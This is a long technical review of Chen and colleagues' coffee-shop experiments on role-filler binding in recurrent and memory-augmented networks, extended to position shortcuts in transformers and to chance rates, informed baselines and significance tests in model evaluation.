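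For each role, they then used 80 of the stories to fit a linear formula that predicts the filler's vector from the recorded numbers. The method, ridge regression, chooses a table of coefficients W that minimises

Σ |yⱼ − W mⱼ|² + |W|²,

where mⱼ is the recorded memory for story j, yⱼ is the correct filler's vector, and |W|² is the sum of the squared coefficients. This last term favours small coefficients, which reduces the risk of fitting accidents in the 80 stories.

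The researchers applied the formula to the other 20 stories and ranked all the candidate words by their similarity to the predicted vector. They scored each prediction as 1 minus the ratio of the correct filler's rank to the number of candidates, so tenth place among 100 candidates scores 0.9. If the recorded numbers contained no usable information about the filler, the average score would be about 0.5.

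By the end of the story, only the Subject could be decoded above chance from the hidden states of the plain recurrent network and the LSTM. Decoding scores for a filler rose when its word arrived and fell as more words came in. The hidden states of the two successful networks mostly showed the same pattern, but in their external memories the scores rose when the filler arrived and stayed high until the query. Chen and colleagues conclude that the hidden state passes each filler to the external memory, which keeps it.

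The read and write strengths of the Differentiable Neural Computer show that it learned to find the right filler again by generally using different memory slots for different roles. For every test story, the researchers recorded which slot had the highest write strength when a role's filler arrived, and which had the highest read strength when the query came. The slots used for writing the Poet, for example, largely matched those used for reading after "QPoet".

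Storage by location explains why the method works for new fillers, because the choice of slot depends on the role and the slot can hold any vector. A slot has room for only 20 numbers and a filler has 50, so the slot can hold only a compressed copy, but that would still be enough to identify the filler. If the network kept 20 of the 50 independent directions in a random vector, the restored vector would have a cosine of about √(20/50) = 0.63 with the original. Its cosine with an unrelated word would usually be within 0.14 of zero, so the correct filler would nearly always be the closest.

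These analyses are correlational. A filler can be decodable from a part of the network that doesn't affect the answer, and Chen and colleagues didn't change the contents of the memory to see whether the answers changed. The evidence for storage in the external memory is strongest for the Differentiable Neural Computer, where the decoding results, the slots used and the correct answers all agree.

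### Why the variety of fillers mattered

All four networks, including the two with external memory, failed on new fillers after training on six per role. The networks therefore needed varied fillers in training, as well as a suitable memory, to use that memory for arbitrary vectors. The larger vocabulary in Experiment 3 did not in itself make the task easier, since guessing would have succeeded less often with 126 candidate words than with the 50 in Experiment 2.

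The experiments compare a very small pool of fillers with an endless supply, so they don't show how many would have been enough. Chen and colleagues list this as a question for future work. The answer probably depends on the task. Tong and Pehlevan showed that a network can manage with very few vectors when it only has to detect whether two of them match, whereas the coffee-shop task requires it to reproduce the filler.

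The need for varied training also depends on the network. *A Memory-Augmented Neural Network Model of Abstract Rule Learning* responds directly to the coffee-shop results with a task that shows a row of three pictures, then repeats them in a different order with the last one missing. The Emergent Symbol Binding Network, which keeps pictures separate from the part of the network that learns the rule, trained on 360 problems made from only five pictures. It then chose the missing picture from four options almost perfectly when all the pictures were new. The accuracy of the LSTM and a Neural Turing Machine fell as the number of training pictures shrank. The networks in the coffee-shop experiments needed varied training, but a design that separates roles from fillers can work with much less.

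The same study questions whether the coffee-shop fillers were new enough. It argues that with enough random vectors of only 50 numbers, a test filler might be similar to one from training, and the network could interpolate between them. Close matches must have been extremely rare, because two random vectors of this length have about a one-in-a-trillion chance of a cosine above 0.8, and one pass through 112 stories supplies at most 672 new fillers. But the earlier objection about mixtures of old vectors still applies. Any 50 linearly independent fillers span the whole space, so weights trained on many fillers can treat a new one correctly without having received a similar one. One of the article's reviewers also raised this point and argued that "novel" was the wrong word for such fillers.

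### Whether the task requires external memory

After unlimited filler training, only the networks with external memory answered all six queries. This may be because they had more storage space. Six fillers of 50 numbers each come to 300 numbers, while a 50-unit LSTM holds 100 in its hidden and cell states combined. The external memories added about 2,500.

Chen and colleagues therefore also trained larger LSTMs, some with 2,500 hidden units and others with three layers. Test accuracy reached only 25 to 30%, and most of that could come from the Subject query alone. The wide version had more temporary storage than the Fast Weights table and about 25 million trained weights, compared with about 20,000 in the original LSTM, so lack of space can't be the whole explanation.

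One of the article's peer reviewers gave a more specific explanation, which PeerJ published in the article's *Review History* (2021). According to the reviewer, the successful designs can keep a filler's vector unchanged. An ordinary recurrent network passes the vector repeatedly through trained weights, which can distort it towards the kinds of vector that were common in training. The fast-weights table changes by the same rule whatever fillers came before, and a memory slot can hold any vector. The article adopts much of this reasoning and proposes that external memory keeps a filler's representation independent of its role.

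Chen and colleagues say that their results show which networks are sufficient for the task, and that an even larger LSTM might learn all six queries without external memory. Neither they nor their reviewers claim that an LSTM cannot do the task. Their earlier results support this caution. In 2018, an LSTM trained on a single query could learn either the Subject or the Poet, and one that began with the Poet query went on to learn both. The LSTM could therefore bind a filler whose position varied, and part of its difficulty was learning several queries at once.

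All four designs also used the same learning rate, 0.0001, which sets how far the weights move after each error. The researchers wanted to show that some network could learn the task, and did not compare other settings. Later work on recurrent networks suggests that searching for the best learning rate might have changed the ranking of the four designs.

### What later work found about memory and recall

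Much of this later work uses a test called associative recall. A network reads a list of pairs, such as letters with numbers, and must then return the partner of a given item. The coffee-shop task is similar. Its pairs are roles and fillers, but the network must infer the role from the frame word.

Earlier researchers had reported that recurrent networks pass a demanding version of the test only if their hidden state has about as many numbers as the sequence has items. *Revisiting associative recall in modern recurrent models* (2025) attributes part of this apparent limit to training. Tuning the learning rate carefully improved recurrent models in general, and could determine whether Mamba, a widely used recurrent design, solved the task at all. Attention-based models were less sensitive to the learning rate. A comparison that tries only a few learning rates can therefore make recurrent networks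 look worse than they are.

*Anatomy of Associative Recall in Fixed-State Recurrences* (Boesch and Wee, 2026) compared newer recurrent models by changing one component at a time while keeping memory size fixed. The largest effect came from a short convolution, which mixes each item with the few items just before it. Adding it raised recall accuracy by about 0.5, on a scale from 0 to 1, in both model families tested. In some earlier comparisons, researchers had included this convolution in Mamba but not in its rivals, and had attributed the difference in results to the design of the memory. In a coffee-shop story, the convolution would combine "poet_performs" with the name that follows, which is the pairing the network has to store.

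Boesch and Wee also found that models able to recall 32 pairs fell to chance when they had to retrieve only four pairs from among many irrelevant items, regardless of sequence length. Greater capacity did not remove this weakness. According to their title, a curriculum, a planned order of training examples, overcomes it. Recall in a recurrent network thus depends on how much it can hold and what it has learned to ignore, and training can change both.

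The line between hidden state and external memory has also become less clear. Chen and colleagues counted the fast-weights table as external memory. Irie and Gershman, in *Fast weight programming and linear transformers*, describe such tables as the hidden state of a recurrent network, with the numbers arranged in a matrix instead of a list. They treat these networks as an established family that grew out of recent progress in language modelling. By their description, the Fast Weights network succeeded because its hidden state had a different form and update rule.

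The Neural Turing Machine's results on identity rules showed that a separate memory is not enough for abstraction either. According to *The Relational Bottleneck as an Inductive Bias for Efficient Abstraction* (2023), this is because most external memories don't keep information about particular objects away from the part of the network that controls the memory. That part can then learn to depend on the objects in its training examples, as all the networks did in Experiment 2.

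Transformers provide the clearest evidence that binding does not require a specially built memory. Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025), in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, trained one on short computer programs. Each program had 16 lines that set a letter equal to a number or another letter, such as "k=2" and "j=k", followed by a line naming the letter whose value the network had to give. To find it, the network had to follow a chain of up to four assignments and ignore irrelevant ones. After training on 450,000 programs, it answered correctly on more than 99.9% of programs it had not seen.

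For much of its training, the transformer relied on positions. Its accuracy jumped from 12% to 56% when it learned to return a number from the first or second line, where the answer often was. It learned to follow the chains only much later, and even then it kept using the first line in some cases when that gave the right answer.

Wu and colleagues also intervened on the network's internal vectors, which the coffee-shop study did not do. They ran the network on a second program that started the chain with a different number, then copied selected vectors from that run into the run on the original program. When they copied the vectors that carried the value along the chain, the answer often changed to the new number. A transformer keeps a vector for every position in its input, and this one had learned to use them as memory locations. The result is evidence about whether a network needs a dedicated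 memory, but it doesn't show whether this network could have bound a symbol it had never seen, because the letters and digits were the same in training and test.

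## Inserting a nonsense word so that positions cannot be memorised

New fillers prevent a network from answering with remembered words, but not from answering by position. A rule such as "return the second word" works as well for "Clkwef" as for "Alice", so a test with disjoint vocabularies can't detect it.

Chen and colleagues argue in their 2019 draft that the networks can't memorise a position for each query, because the events vary from story to story. That holds for five of the six queries, but the Subject is always the second word. The researchers also inserted a padding word, which makes every position a little less predictable.

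### Where the Friend can appear

The Friend first appears at the end of "sit_down [Subject] [Friend]", so its position depends on which events come before "sit_down". According to the state table, "begin" and its filler take up two words, "order_drink" and its fillers take up three, and "too_expensive" and its filler take up two.

| Events before "sit_down" | Words used | Friend's first position | Position if padding comes earlier |
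|---|---|---|---|
| begin | 2 | 5 | 6 |
| begin, order_drink | 2 + 3 = 5 | 8 | 9 |
| begin, order_drink, too_expensive | 2 + 3 + 2 = 7 | 10 | 11 |

The rule "copy word 5" therefore works only if the Subject sits down at once. In the other stories, word 5 is the Drink. If the program chooses each available arrow with equal probability, half of all stories go straight to "sit_down", so the rule is right half the time. Experiment 3 instead used each of the 24 state sequences once per query. The Subject sits down at once in eight of them, so the rule would be right a third of the time.

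"Copy word 10" does slightly better, because the Friend's name comes up again later. It works in the eight sequences with an expensive drink and in two others, one of which is the sample story about Alice, Bob and Chris, where Bob is both the fifth and the tenth word. That makes 10 of the 24 sequences (42%), and no other position counted from the start of the story does better. So even without padding, the events in Experiment 3 vary enough that a fixed-position rule for the Friend works in fewer than half of the sequences.

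### What one padding word changes

The padding word is a random vector that stands for no other word in the vocabulary. Chen and colleagues put one copy at a random point in each story and the rest before the query, which makes all inputs the same length. The longest possible story has 26 words. If that story sets the length, the 15-word sample story gets one copy inserted and 11 at the end, and the query is always word 28.

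Suppose the inserted copy is equally likely to land in any gap, including the ones before the first word and after the last. A story of L words has L + 1 gaps, and p of them come before word p. The padding therefore moves the filler at word p with probability

p / (L + 1).

In the sample story, Bob's first mention moves from word 5 to word 6 with probability 5/16, or 31%. Across all stories, the Friend can now first appear at word 5, 6, 8, 9, 10 or 11.

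"Copy word 5" now works only when the story has the short opening and the padding word comes after the Friend. The eight sequences with this opening have 14 to 21 words, and on average the Friend stays at word 5 in 73% of cases. The padding lowers the rule's accuracy from 33% to 24% if all 24 sequences are equally common, and from 50% to 36% if half of the stories have the short opening.

The padding protects the Subject query least, although the shortcut is strongest there. "Copy word 2" fails only if the padding lands in one of the first two gaps, which happens about 10% of the time on average, so the rule is still right in about 90% of stories. Putting zero to nine copies of the nonsense word at the start, with each number equally likely, would reduce the rule's accuracy to 10%.

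A network could still find the Subject by position if it learned to skip the padding when counting. The padding word has the same vector in every story, so a network could well learn to recognise it, and the second word other than padding is always the Subject. In the reviews PeerJ published, one reviewer asked for details of the number and frequency of padding words, both of which matter a good deal by the calculation above.

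### Other cues that the padding leaves in place

Inserting a word doesn't change the order of events or how often each filler occurs. Every story names the Subject five to eight times, the Friend two or three times, the Poet once or twice, and any other filler once. A network that always returned the most frequent filler would therefore answer every Subject query correctly, wherever the padding was inserted and whatever the names were. For this query, it would meet both conditions for structure defined earlier (renaming and inserted words) without using any information about who did what.

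Such a rule takes very little computation. If different words are treated as exactly at right angles, the sum of the 15 word vectors in the unpadded sample story has a cosine similarity of 0.78 with Alice, 0.47 with Bob and 0.16 with Chris. The usual read-out therefore returns "Alice".

The most obvious evidence that position matters is that, after unlimited filler training, the LSTM could answer only the Subject query. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the Subject's fixed place. But the Subject is also the most repeated filler and the last word of every story, and either fact could make it easier to retain. The researchers did not train the same networks with and without the padding word, so its effect on the results is unknown.

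### The order of training

In the 2018 experiments, Chen and colleagues trained LSTMs on the Subject and Poet queries in two stages. In the first stage, every story ended with the same query. In the second, stories could end with either. The LSTM that started with the Poet query learned to answer both, while the one that started with the Subject query learned to answer only that one. An LSTM trained on both queries from the beginning also learned to answer only the Subject query.

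The researchers suggest that the network "latches onto" a simpler method that works for the Subject but not for the Poet. The state table supports this explanation. The Poet's first mention can be at word 7, 8, 10, 11, 12 or 13, and no fixed position gives the right name in more than a third of the 24 sequences. Returning the most frequent filler never works. A network that starts with the Poet query must therefore use something like the frame word "poet_performs", and it can find the Subject the same way, after "begin".

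Whether the LSTM learned both queries therefore depended on whether a shortcut was available early in training. The experiment covers only one design and one pair of queries, and it can't show whether the simpler method used position, frequency or something else. It suggests that starting with the easiest examples, as planned training orders usually do, can hinder learning when those examples have a shortcut.

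### Moving whole events

Chen and colleagues also tested a much larger change of position. They trained networks on a simpler story whose events always came in the same order:

begin subject sit subject friend announce emcee perform poet consume dessert drink goodbye

For the test, they moved the last four words to the front:

consume dessert drink goodbye begin subject sit subject friend announce emcee perform poet

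The frame words still came directly before the same fillers, but every person's name moved four places.

| Role | Place in training | Place in test | What the test story has in the old place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | 2 | 6 | the dessert |
| Friend | 5 | 9 | "begin" |
| Emcee | 7 | 11 | "sit" |
| Poet | 9 | 13 | the Friend |

No network consistently gave correct answers about the shuffled story. (Puebla, Martin and Doumas had earlier tested other network designs on shuffled story segments.) In a report that PeerJ published, one reviewer asked whether this result meant that a network told about John's evening in the wrong sequence could not say what he had ordered. If so, the reviewer wrote, it was "a clear indication of failing to perform role-binding".

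In the article's discussion, Chen and colleagues accept that the networks rely on similarities between the structure of training and test stories. They speculate that a large enough network, trained on enough shuffled stories, could learn to recognise each event from its frame words alone and ignore the order. Another reviewer had pointed them to a study in which networks learned even randomly assigned labels. They reply that those networks learned the labels during training, whereas their own were trained on one order and tested on another.

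The reviewer is right about the behaviour, since a person who heard the same events out of order could still name the poet. But the test is harder than the main experiments. Most roles change position in the coffee-shop graph, but here each role kept one position throughout training, apart from any shift by a padding word. Counting positions therefore gave the same answers as reading the frame words, and nothing in training favoured reading them. The failure shows what networks learn from stories with a single order. The Fast Weights network and the Differentiable Neural Computer that answered all six coffee-shop queries had trained on 24 sequences, and Chen and colleagues do not report a shuffled test for them.

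### Shifting positions in a transformer

In a transformer, an experimenter can shift positions without adding a word. Attention by itself takes no account of word order, so the network also needs a position encoding, which represents each word's place in the text. In older language models such as GPT-2 and BERT, each place has its own learned vector. The input for the word at place i is

xᵢ = wᵢ + pᵢ,

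where wᵢ is the word's embedding and pᵢ is the vector for that place. This is an absolute position encoding. To shift a sentence by 100 places, the experimenter uses p₁₀₁ for the first word, p₁₀₂ for the second, and so on. The words and the distances between them stay the same.

Sinha, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2022), in *The Curious Case of Absolute Position Embeddings*, applied such shifts to four families of language model. One test was whether a model assigned higher probability to grammatical sentences than to ungrammatical ones. Every family except RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, did much worse on shifted sentences. GPT-2 gave more than 70% of the sentences their highest probability when they were not shifted. Performance also fell when the researchers trained models further on particular tasks with one shift and tested them with another. The researchers call this reliance on familiar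 positions "position shortcuts", and they found that larger models were no more robust to shifts.

Ordinary padding can have the same effect. Kasa, Kasa and Negi (2026), in *Same Text, Different Prediction*, trained text classifiers from scratch and varied only the amount of padding around each text. They padded texts on the left for the GPT-2 classifiers, so a text of 15 tokens (words or pieces of words) occupied positions 5 to 19 when padded to 20 tokens, and 15 to 29 when padded to 30. The attention mechanism ignored the padding, but the label still differed in about one in five comparisons. They padded texts on the right for the BERT classifiers, which leaves the positions of the real tokens unchanged, and none of the labels changed. When Kasa and colleagues numbered only the real tokens, the effect disappeared.

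*Relative Positions Generalize, Absolute Positions Memorize* (Singh, Mishra and Raut, 2026) explains how such failures arise in a task where only position matters. A network with a single attention operation reads a list of random symbols and must return the one that comes K places before the last. It trained on lists of 8 to 16 symbols and was tested on lists of up to 48. With K = 1 and learned absolute positions, it was always right at the trained lengths but scored about 7% on longer lists, where guessing would score 5%. Its attention stayed on a fixed place within the range it had trained on. The vectors for places beyond the 16th never occur in training, so training never adjusts them to the task. One-hot inputs fail on new items for the same reason.

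The same network with a rotary position encoding still scored 83% at length 48. This encoding, which many current language models use, rotates a word's internal vectors by angles proportional to its place. If R_t is the rotation for place t, the attention score between a word at place n and an earlier word at place t is proportional to

(R_n q) · (R_t k) = q · (R_{t−n} k),

where q and k are vectors computed from the two words. Only the difference t − n remains, so adding 100 to both places changes nothing. The gradual loss of accuracy has another cause. Attention divides a fixed total among all the symbols, and a longer list leaves less for the right one.

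Shifting the whole text therefore cannot test what a model with rotary encoding has learned, because the model will pass regardless. *Language Models Are Implicitly Continuous* (2025) reports that shifting the positions did not affect the output of Llama 3, a rotary model, for "The capital of France is". Kasa and colleagues likewise found that the labels from Qwen3, another rotary model, did not change even with padding on the left. Sinha and colleagues had already noted that models with relative encodings would need a different kind of test.

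Inserting a word in the middle of the text is one such test, because it changes the distances between the words before it and the words after it. In the coffee-shop inputs, the query is always word 28 and the Subject is normally word 2. A rotary transformer could learn to return the word 26 places before the query, and this rule would still work if the whole input were shifted. The rule fails if a padding word comes before the Subject, but by the earlier calculation that happens in only about 10% of stories.

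### Random positions in training

Position encodings also allow a stronger version of the padding method. *SHAPE* (2021) trains a transformer with absolute positions that all shift by the same random amount. The trained network's internal vectors were almost identical whether a text started at place 0 or place 500. In 2023, Ruoss and colleagues also randomised the distances between words. Their method draws random whole numbers from a wide range, sorts them, and assigns them to the words in order. Five words might have places 3, 17, 18, 40 and 96 instead of 1 to 5. The words stay in the same order, as if a random number of invisible padding words had been inserted in each gap.

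Mehta, Yin and Durrett (2026), in *Randomized YaRN Improves Length Generalization for Long-Context Reasoning*, combined this method with YaRN, which adapts rotary encodings to longer texts. They also widened the range of random positions step by step during training. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a model with about 7 billion weights, on texts of up to 8,000 tokens and tested it on texts of 128,000 tokens. On a task that requires combining three facts scattered through the text, it scored 83.9%, compared with 67.2% after training with YaRN and ordinary positions.

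To separate the effect of random positions from that of gradually widening their range, Mehta and colleagues used a second test, in which a model must find the right passage in a long conversation. On conversations longer than those in training, the average score was 59.3% with ordinary positions, 66.5% with random positions drawn from the full range from the start, and 72.7% with gradual widening. Random positions therefore helped even without gradual widening. This is close to the comparison missing from the coffee-shop experiments, but it measures how well a model handles longer texts, and random positions also expose the model to high position numbers that short texts never reach.

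The positions do not have to be whole numbers. Shimizu, Taniguchi and Matsuo (2026), in *Position Encoding with Random Float Sampling Enhances Length Generalization of Transformers*, sampled positions from a continuous range and also got better results on texts longer than those in training.

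## How the number of candidate answers sets the chance rate

New fillers and shifted positions make it harder to succeed by memorising, but a network can still answer correctly by luck. The chance of this depends on the number of candidate answers.

### Where 1/N comes from

Suppose each question has N candidate answers, exactly one of them right, and a guesser picks each candidate with probability 1/N whatever the question. If P(a) is the share of questions whose right answer is a, the guesser's expected accuracy is

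Σ P(a) × 1/N = 1/N,

because the shares add up to 1. Yauney and Mimno (2024), in *Stronger Random Baselines for In-Context Learning*, use this argument to show that the balance of the answers doesn't matter. Even if "Alice" is the right answer to 90% of the questions, a uniform guesser with 50 words to choose from is right 2% of the time.

The balance of correct answers in the test matters if the guesses are not uniform. A network that always gives the same answer scores the percentage of questions for which that answer is correct. *SwaFlow* (2026), a study of language models that produce text by recovering it from noise, reports an example on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions. The models scored below 50%, the same as if they had always answered "no".

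A coffee-shop network that outputs pure noise guesses uniformly when averaged over random draws of the word vectors. The vectors all come from the same distribution, so each is equally likely to lie closest to a random output. Once the vectors are fixed, however, words with more empty space around them are chosen more often.

If the number of options (N) varies between questions, the chance rate is the average of 1/N over the questions. *A System 1 Decision Model for Medical Multiple-Choice Questions* (Mantha, 2026) uses a test with 3,822 four-option questions and 20 three-option ones, so the chance rate is 25.04%. In *SwaFlow*, three of the six tasks have two options and three have four, so the average chance rate across tasks is 37.5%. Averaging the numbers of options first would wrongly give 33.3%, because the average is three.

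### The coffee-shop rates

In the first two coffee-shop experiments, the networks chose from 50 words, so the chance rate was 1/50, or 2%. In Experiment 3, the candidates were 30 words from the initial vocabulary and all the new filler vectors in the current batch, the group of stories that a network processes together. A test batch had 16 stories with six new vectors each, which makes

30 + 16 × 6 = 126 candidates,

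and a chance rate of 0.8%.

Researchers usually choose a batch size for speed or memory, but here it also sets the chance rate. Batches of four stories would have given 54 candidates and a rate of 1.9%, and batches of 64 would have given 414 candidates and a rate of 0.2%. An early version of the article, *Learning to Apply Schematic Knowledge to Novel Instances* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2019), had 44 candidates in the first two experiments (2.3%) and 75 to 80 in the third (about 1.3%). Those batches contained four stories with 12 new vectors each, so the change to 0.8% reflects both the batch size and the number of vectors per story. Captions in the 2021 supplement still give 2.3% for the first two experiments.

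In the 2021 article, Chen and colleagues give a chance rate of 0.02% for a test with a pool of 1,000 fillers, but 1,000 fillers and a dozen or so other words would give a rate of about 0.1%. A rate of 0.02% would require 5,000 candidates. They may have added a percent sign to the fraction 0.02, which equals the 2% chance rate in the earlier experiments. The error doesn't affect their conclusions, because the best networks scored 100% on that test.

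### Simple rules that beat chance

A chance rate of 0.8% is easy to beat because at most six of the 126 candidates are fillers in the current story. The rest are frame words, query words and fillers from other stories. A network that has learned only to repeat a name from the story scores far above chance.

An informed baseline is a better standard. It is the accuracy of a simple rule that uses some cue but not the structure under test. For Experiment 3, several such baselines can be calculated from the 24 state sequences and the 112 pairings of a sequence with an answerable query, if every pairing has equal weight.

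Always naming the Subject is right for one query per sequence, so it scores 24/112, or 21%. Guessing at random among the fillers in the story has the same expected score, because a story with k roles has k answerable queries and each guess is right with probability 1/k. A network that answers the Subject query correctly and guesses among the remaining fillers for the other queries gets two right per sequence on average, or 48/112 (43%).

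A rule based on positions does better still. According to the state table, a Drink can only come straight after the opening, so it is always word 5, although Chen and colleagues describe every role except the Subject as variable in position. Without padding, a network could memorise one position for each query and correctly answer all 24 Subject queries, all 16 Drink queries, 10 of 24 Friend queries, 8 of 24 Poet queries, 4 of 12 Emcee queries and 2 of 12 Dessert queries.

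| Rule | Expected correct answers out of 112 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Guess among all 126 candidates | 0.9 | 0.8% |
| Always name the Subject | 24 | 21% |
| Guess among the story's own fillers | 24 | 21% |
| Know the Subject, guess among the other fillers | 48 | 43% |
| Copy the best fixed position for each query (no padding) | 64 | 57% |

The padding word makes the last rule less accurate. Inserting one copy at a random position leaves the Subject at word 2 in about 90% of cases and the Drink at word 5 in about 78%. Those two queries alone would still bring the score to 30%.

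The larger LSTMs' accuracy of 25 to 30% is more than 30 times the chance rate, but only 4 to 9 points above the score for always naming the Subject, and well below 43%. If they answered every Subject query correctly, they were right on only 5 to 11% of the other queries, compared with the 27% expected from guessing among the story's other fillers. They probably answered most of those queries with the Subject too, as the small LSTM did in the 2018 experiments.

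Measuring accuracy separately for each query makes it possible to detect a rule such as always naming the Subject, which scores 100% on one query and 0% on five others. Chen and colleagues report accuracy per query for their four main networks, but only overall accuracy for the larger LSTMs.

The informed baselines also depend on weighting the six queries equally. With equal weights, always naming the Subject would score 17%. It would score 23% if the program instead generated stories by following its arrows at random and asked one random answerable query about each.

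Recent tests of language models use informed baselines too. *ArchitectureIQ* (Ren, Guo and colleagues, 2026) asked models to predict which of three recipes for training a neural network would work best. The leading models got about 76% right, where guessing would get 33%. The best of ten human researchers, who each answered 50 of the 500 questions, got 66%. But a small decision tree that relied mainly on learning rates and the type of training algorithm reached 61.8%, and a simple statistical model with 87 features of each question reached 74.2%. The comparison is a little unfair to the language models, since the simple predictors had learned from labelled examples of the task. Even so, rules of thumb can achieve most of the improvement from 33% to 76%.

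Mantha measured how well a model could score on medical exams without reading the question. The model turns the question and each option into vectors and picks the option with the highest cosine similarity, much like the read-out in the coffee-shop experiments. Some answers, such as the names of common drugs, are right more often than others. Picking the option that was most often right in training scored 28.1%, three points above chance. The trained models scored between 33.0% and 46.0%.

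As a further check, Mantha paired each question with the options of another question. A rule that beat chance using only the options would still have done so, but the models' scores fell to chance, so their earlier scores had depended on the question.

### When a score differs from chance

A score can exceed the chance rate by luck, particularly in a short test. The binomial test measures how likely that is. If each of n answers has probability p of being right by guessing, the probability of at least k right answers is

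P(X ≥ k) = Σ C(n, j) pʲ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʲ, summed over j from k to n,

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j answers out of n. Researchers commonly call a result significant if this probability is below 5%.

In one pass through the 112 queries of Experiment 3, uniform guessing with p = 1/126 gives 0.9 right answers on average. The probability of three or more is 6.0%, and that of four or more is 1.3%, so four right answers (3.6% accuracy) are enough for a significant result. Always naming the Subject would also pass this test, with 24 right answers. A significant result can therefore rule out uniform guessing, but it provides no evidence about what the network did instead.

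The same calculation works for an informed baseline, a rule that guesses among the story's own fillers. This rule would get 28 or more right (25%) in about one pass out of five, and 34 or more (30%) in about one out of 60. A score of 25% on a single pass would therefore be weak evidence that the network does more than follow that rule, and 30% would be fairly strong evidence. Both calculations treat the answers as independent, which is optimistic because a network that mishandles one story will probably mishandle similar ones.

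Short tests also affect results for language models. *Evaluating Large Language Models on Computer Science University Exams in Data Structures* (2026) reports that a LLaMA model scored 31% and Mathstral scored 22% on multiple-choice questions with varying numbers of options. Neither score was significantly above the guessing rate.

A score can also be significantly below chance. In Experiment 2, all four networks scored 0% on 3,658 test stories, where uniform guessing would give about 73 right answers on average. The probability of guessing none right is 0.98³⁶⁵⁸, or about 1 in 10³². A network that had learned nothing would have scored near 2%, so these networks must have learned something that led them away from the right answers, namely the training fillers.

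A below-chance score is therefore stronger evidence of memorisation than a score at chance, but it doesn't identify the cause by itself. Always answering "no" on BoolQ also scores below chance, without involving any remembered word. Chen and colleagues could identify the cause because they examined the wrong answers.

### How close the output has to be

The number of candidates affects accuracy even when a network isn't guessing. The right word has to lie closer to the output than every wrong one, and adding wrong words makes it more likely that one of them will be closer.

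The cosine between the output and an unrelated word has a standard deviation of about 0.14, but the highest cosine among many unrelated words will be well above that. It averages about 0.31 for the 49 wrong words of the first two experiments, 0.36 for the 125 wrong words of Experiment 3, and 0.44 for 999 wrong words.

This is still a lenient standard. An output with a cosine of 0.36 to the right word is closer to that word than to any of 125 unrelated words about half the time, although only 13% of its squared length (0.36²) lies in the right direction. At a cosine of 0.5, the right word is the closest about 99% of the time with 125 wrong words and about 91% of the time with 999. A rough copy of the filler that passes this test may therefore fail with a larger vocabulary.

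In the reviews that PeerJ published, one reviewer noted that vocabulary size could affect the results beyond the chance rate, because a look-up over the vocabulary determines each answer, but thought it unlikely to explain the important differences. The calculation supports that view, because Experiment 3 had both the stricter read-out and the better results on new fillers.

Extra candidates also make little difference if a network confuses fillers within a story. Suppose its output is a mixture of Alice's and Bob's vectors, with slightly more of Alice's. Alice is then the closest candidate and Bob the next closest, and adding words from other stories hardly affects the choice between them. The LSTM made this kind of error when it tended to answer with the Subject.

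The decoding analysis used a ranking score instead, which is 1 − r/N for a filler in place r among N candidates. In a random order, the average rank is (N + 1)/2, so the average score is

1 − (N + 1)/(2N) = ½ − 1/(2N).

The chance rate is 49.6% for 126 candidates and stays close to 50% for any large vocabulary. This makes scores easy to compare across experiments, but high scores can mislead. A filler that always ranked tenth out of 126 would score 92%, even though the read-out would never return it.

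### The best of several runs

The chance rate of 1/N applies to a single attempt. Researchers often try several prompts, settings or random starting weights and report the best result, so the fair comparison is with the best of several random guessers.

Yauney and Mimno calculate this stronger baseline. Let F(k) be the probability that one guesser gets at most k answers right. The best of t independent guessers gets at most k right only if all of them do, which has probability F(k)ᵗ. The expected best accuracy on n questions is then

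(1/n) Σ k [F(k)ᵗ − F(k − 1)ᵗ], summed over k from 1 to n.

On 100 two-option questions, a single random guesser scores 50% on average, but the best of ten guessers averages 57.5%. On 1,000 questions, it would take more than 10,000 guessers for the best score to average 57.5%.

Yauney and Mimno tested six language models, each with about 7 billion weights, on 16 tasks with at most 200 questions per task. They included worked examples in the prompt, tried up to 200 choices of examples, and kept the best score. In 255 of 288 experiments, that score was above the ordinary chance rate. In 56 of those 255, or 22%, it was no higher than the best score expected from as many random guessers as there were choices of examples.

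The problem was smaller in published results with fewer attempts or longer tests. When Yauney and Mimno reanalysed a study that had tried ten prompts per task, the stronger baseline overturned 3.3% of the above-chance results on one collection of tasks and 6.0% on another. In a second study, with 320 prompt formats and 1,000 questions per task, it overturned 9.8%. Readers can't always make this correction themselves. Of 20 papers that Yauney and Mimno sampled from a 2023 conference, three stated that they reported the best of several prompts, and only one of those gave the number of evaluations.

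Researchers can avoid this problem by choosing a prompt on one set of questions and testing it once on a fresh set. The ordinary chance rate is then right for the second score. The problem also matters less when scores are very high. Geiger and colleagues graphed only their best settings in the same/different experiments, but with any plausible number of settings, guessing would not have produced nearly perfect accuracy on a long test.

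### Ranking against a sample of candidates

Experiment 3 compared each output with the fillers that happened to be in its batch. Researchers often test recommender systems, programs that suggest films or products, in a similar way. To save time, they rank the right item against a small random sample of the catalogue rather than all of it.

In *On Sampled Metrics for Item Recommendation (Extended Abstract)*, a summary of a 2020 paper, Krichene and Rendle show that ranking the right item among a sample of candidates instead of the full catalogue can change which system comes out best. In their toy example, three systems each rank 10,000 items in five tests. The last two columns show how often the right item is in the top ten, first in the full catalogue and then among 100 candidates (the right item and 99 random wrong ones).

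| System | Rank of the right item in the five tests | Top ten of 10,000 | Top ten of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100, 100, 100, 100, 100 | 0% | 100% |
| B | 40, 40, 8,437, 9,266, 4,482 | 0% | 40% |
| C | 212, 2, 743, 5,342, 1,548 | 20% | 57% |

System A never ranks the right item in the top ten of all 10,000 items, but it gets a perfect score when the right item is ranked against a sample of 99 wrong ones. Only 99 of the 9,999 wrong items rank above the right one, so the sample contains about one of them on average, and the right item usually comes first or second. Repeating the test with new samples doesn't correct the score, because the average itself is wrong.

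Of the measures that Krichene and Rendle examined, only the AUC kept the same expected value under sampling. For an item ranked r out of n, the AUC is (n − r)/(n − 1), which is almost identical to the ranking score in the coffee-shop study. It is stable because it gives every place the same weight, which also makes it a poor measure of whether the right item comes first.

If sampling is unavoidable, Krichene and Rendle suggest estimating the full rank from the sampled one. For a sampled rank s among m wrong items, the estimate is

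1 + (n − 1)(s − 1)/m.

A correction for sampling converts second place among 100 candidates to 102nd place in a catalogue of 10,000. In experiments, such corrections identified the better system more often, but gave noisier estimates. Li, Jin and colleagues developed a new estimator in *Towards Reliable Item Sampling for Recommendation Evaluation* (2022), and note that with basic sampling the errors can still be large for the top few places.

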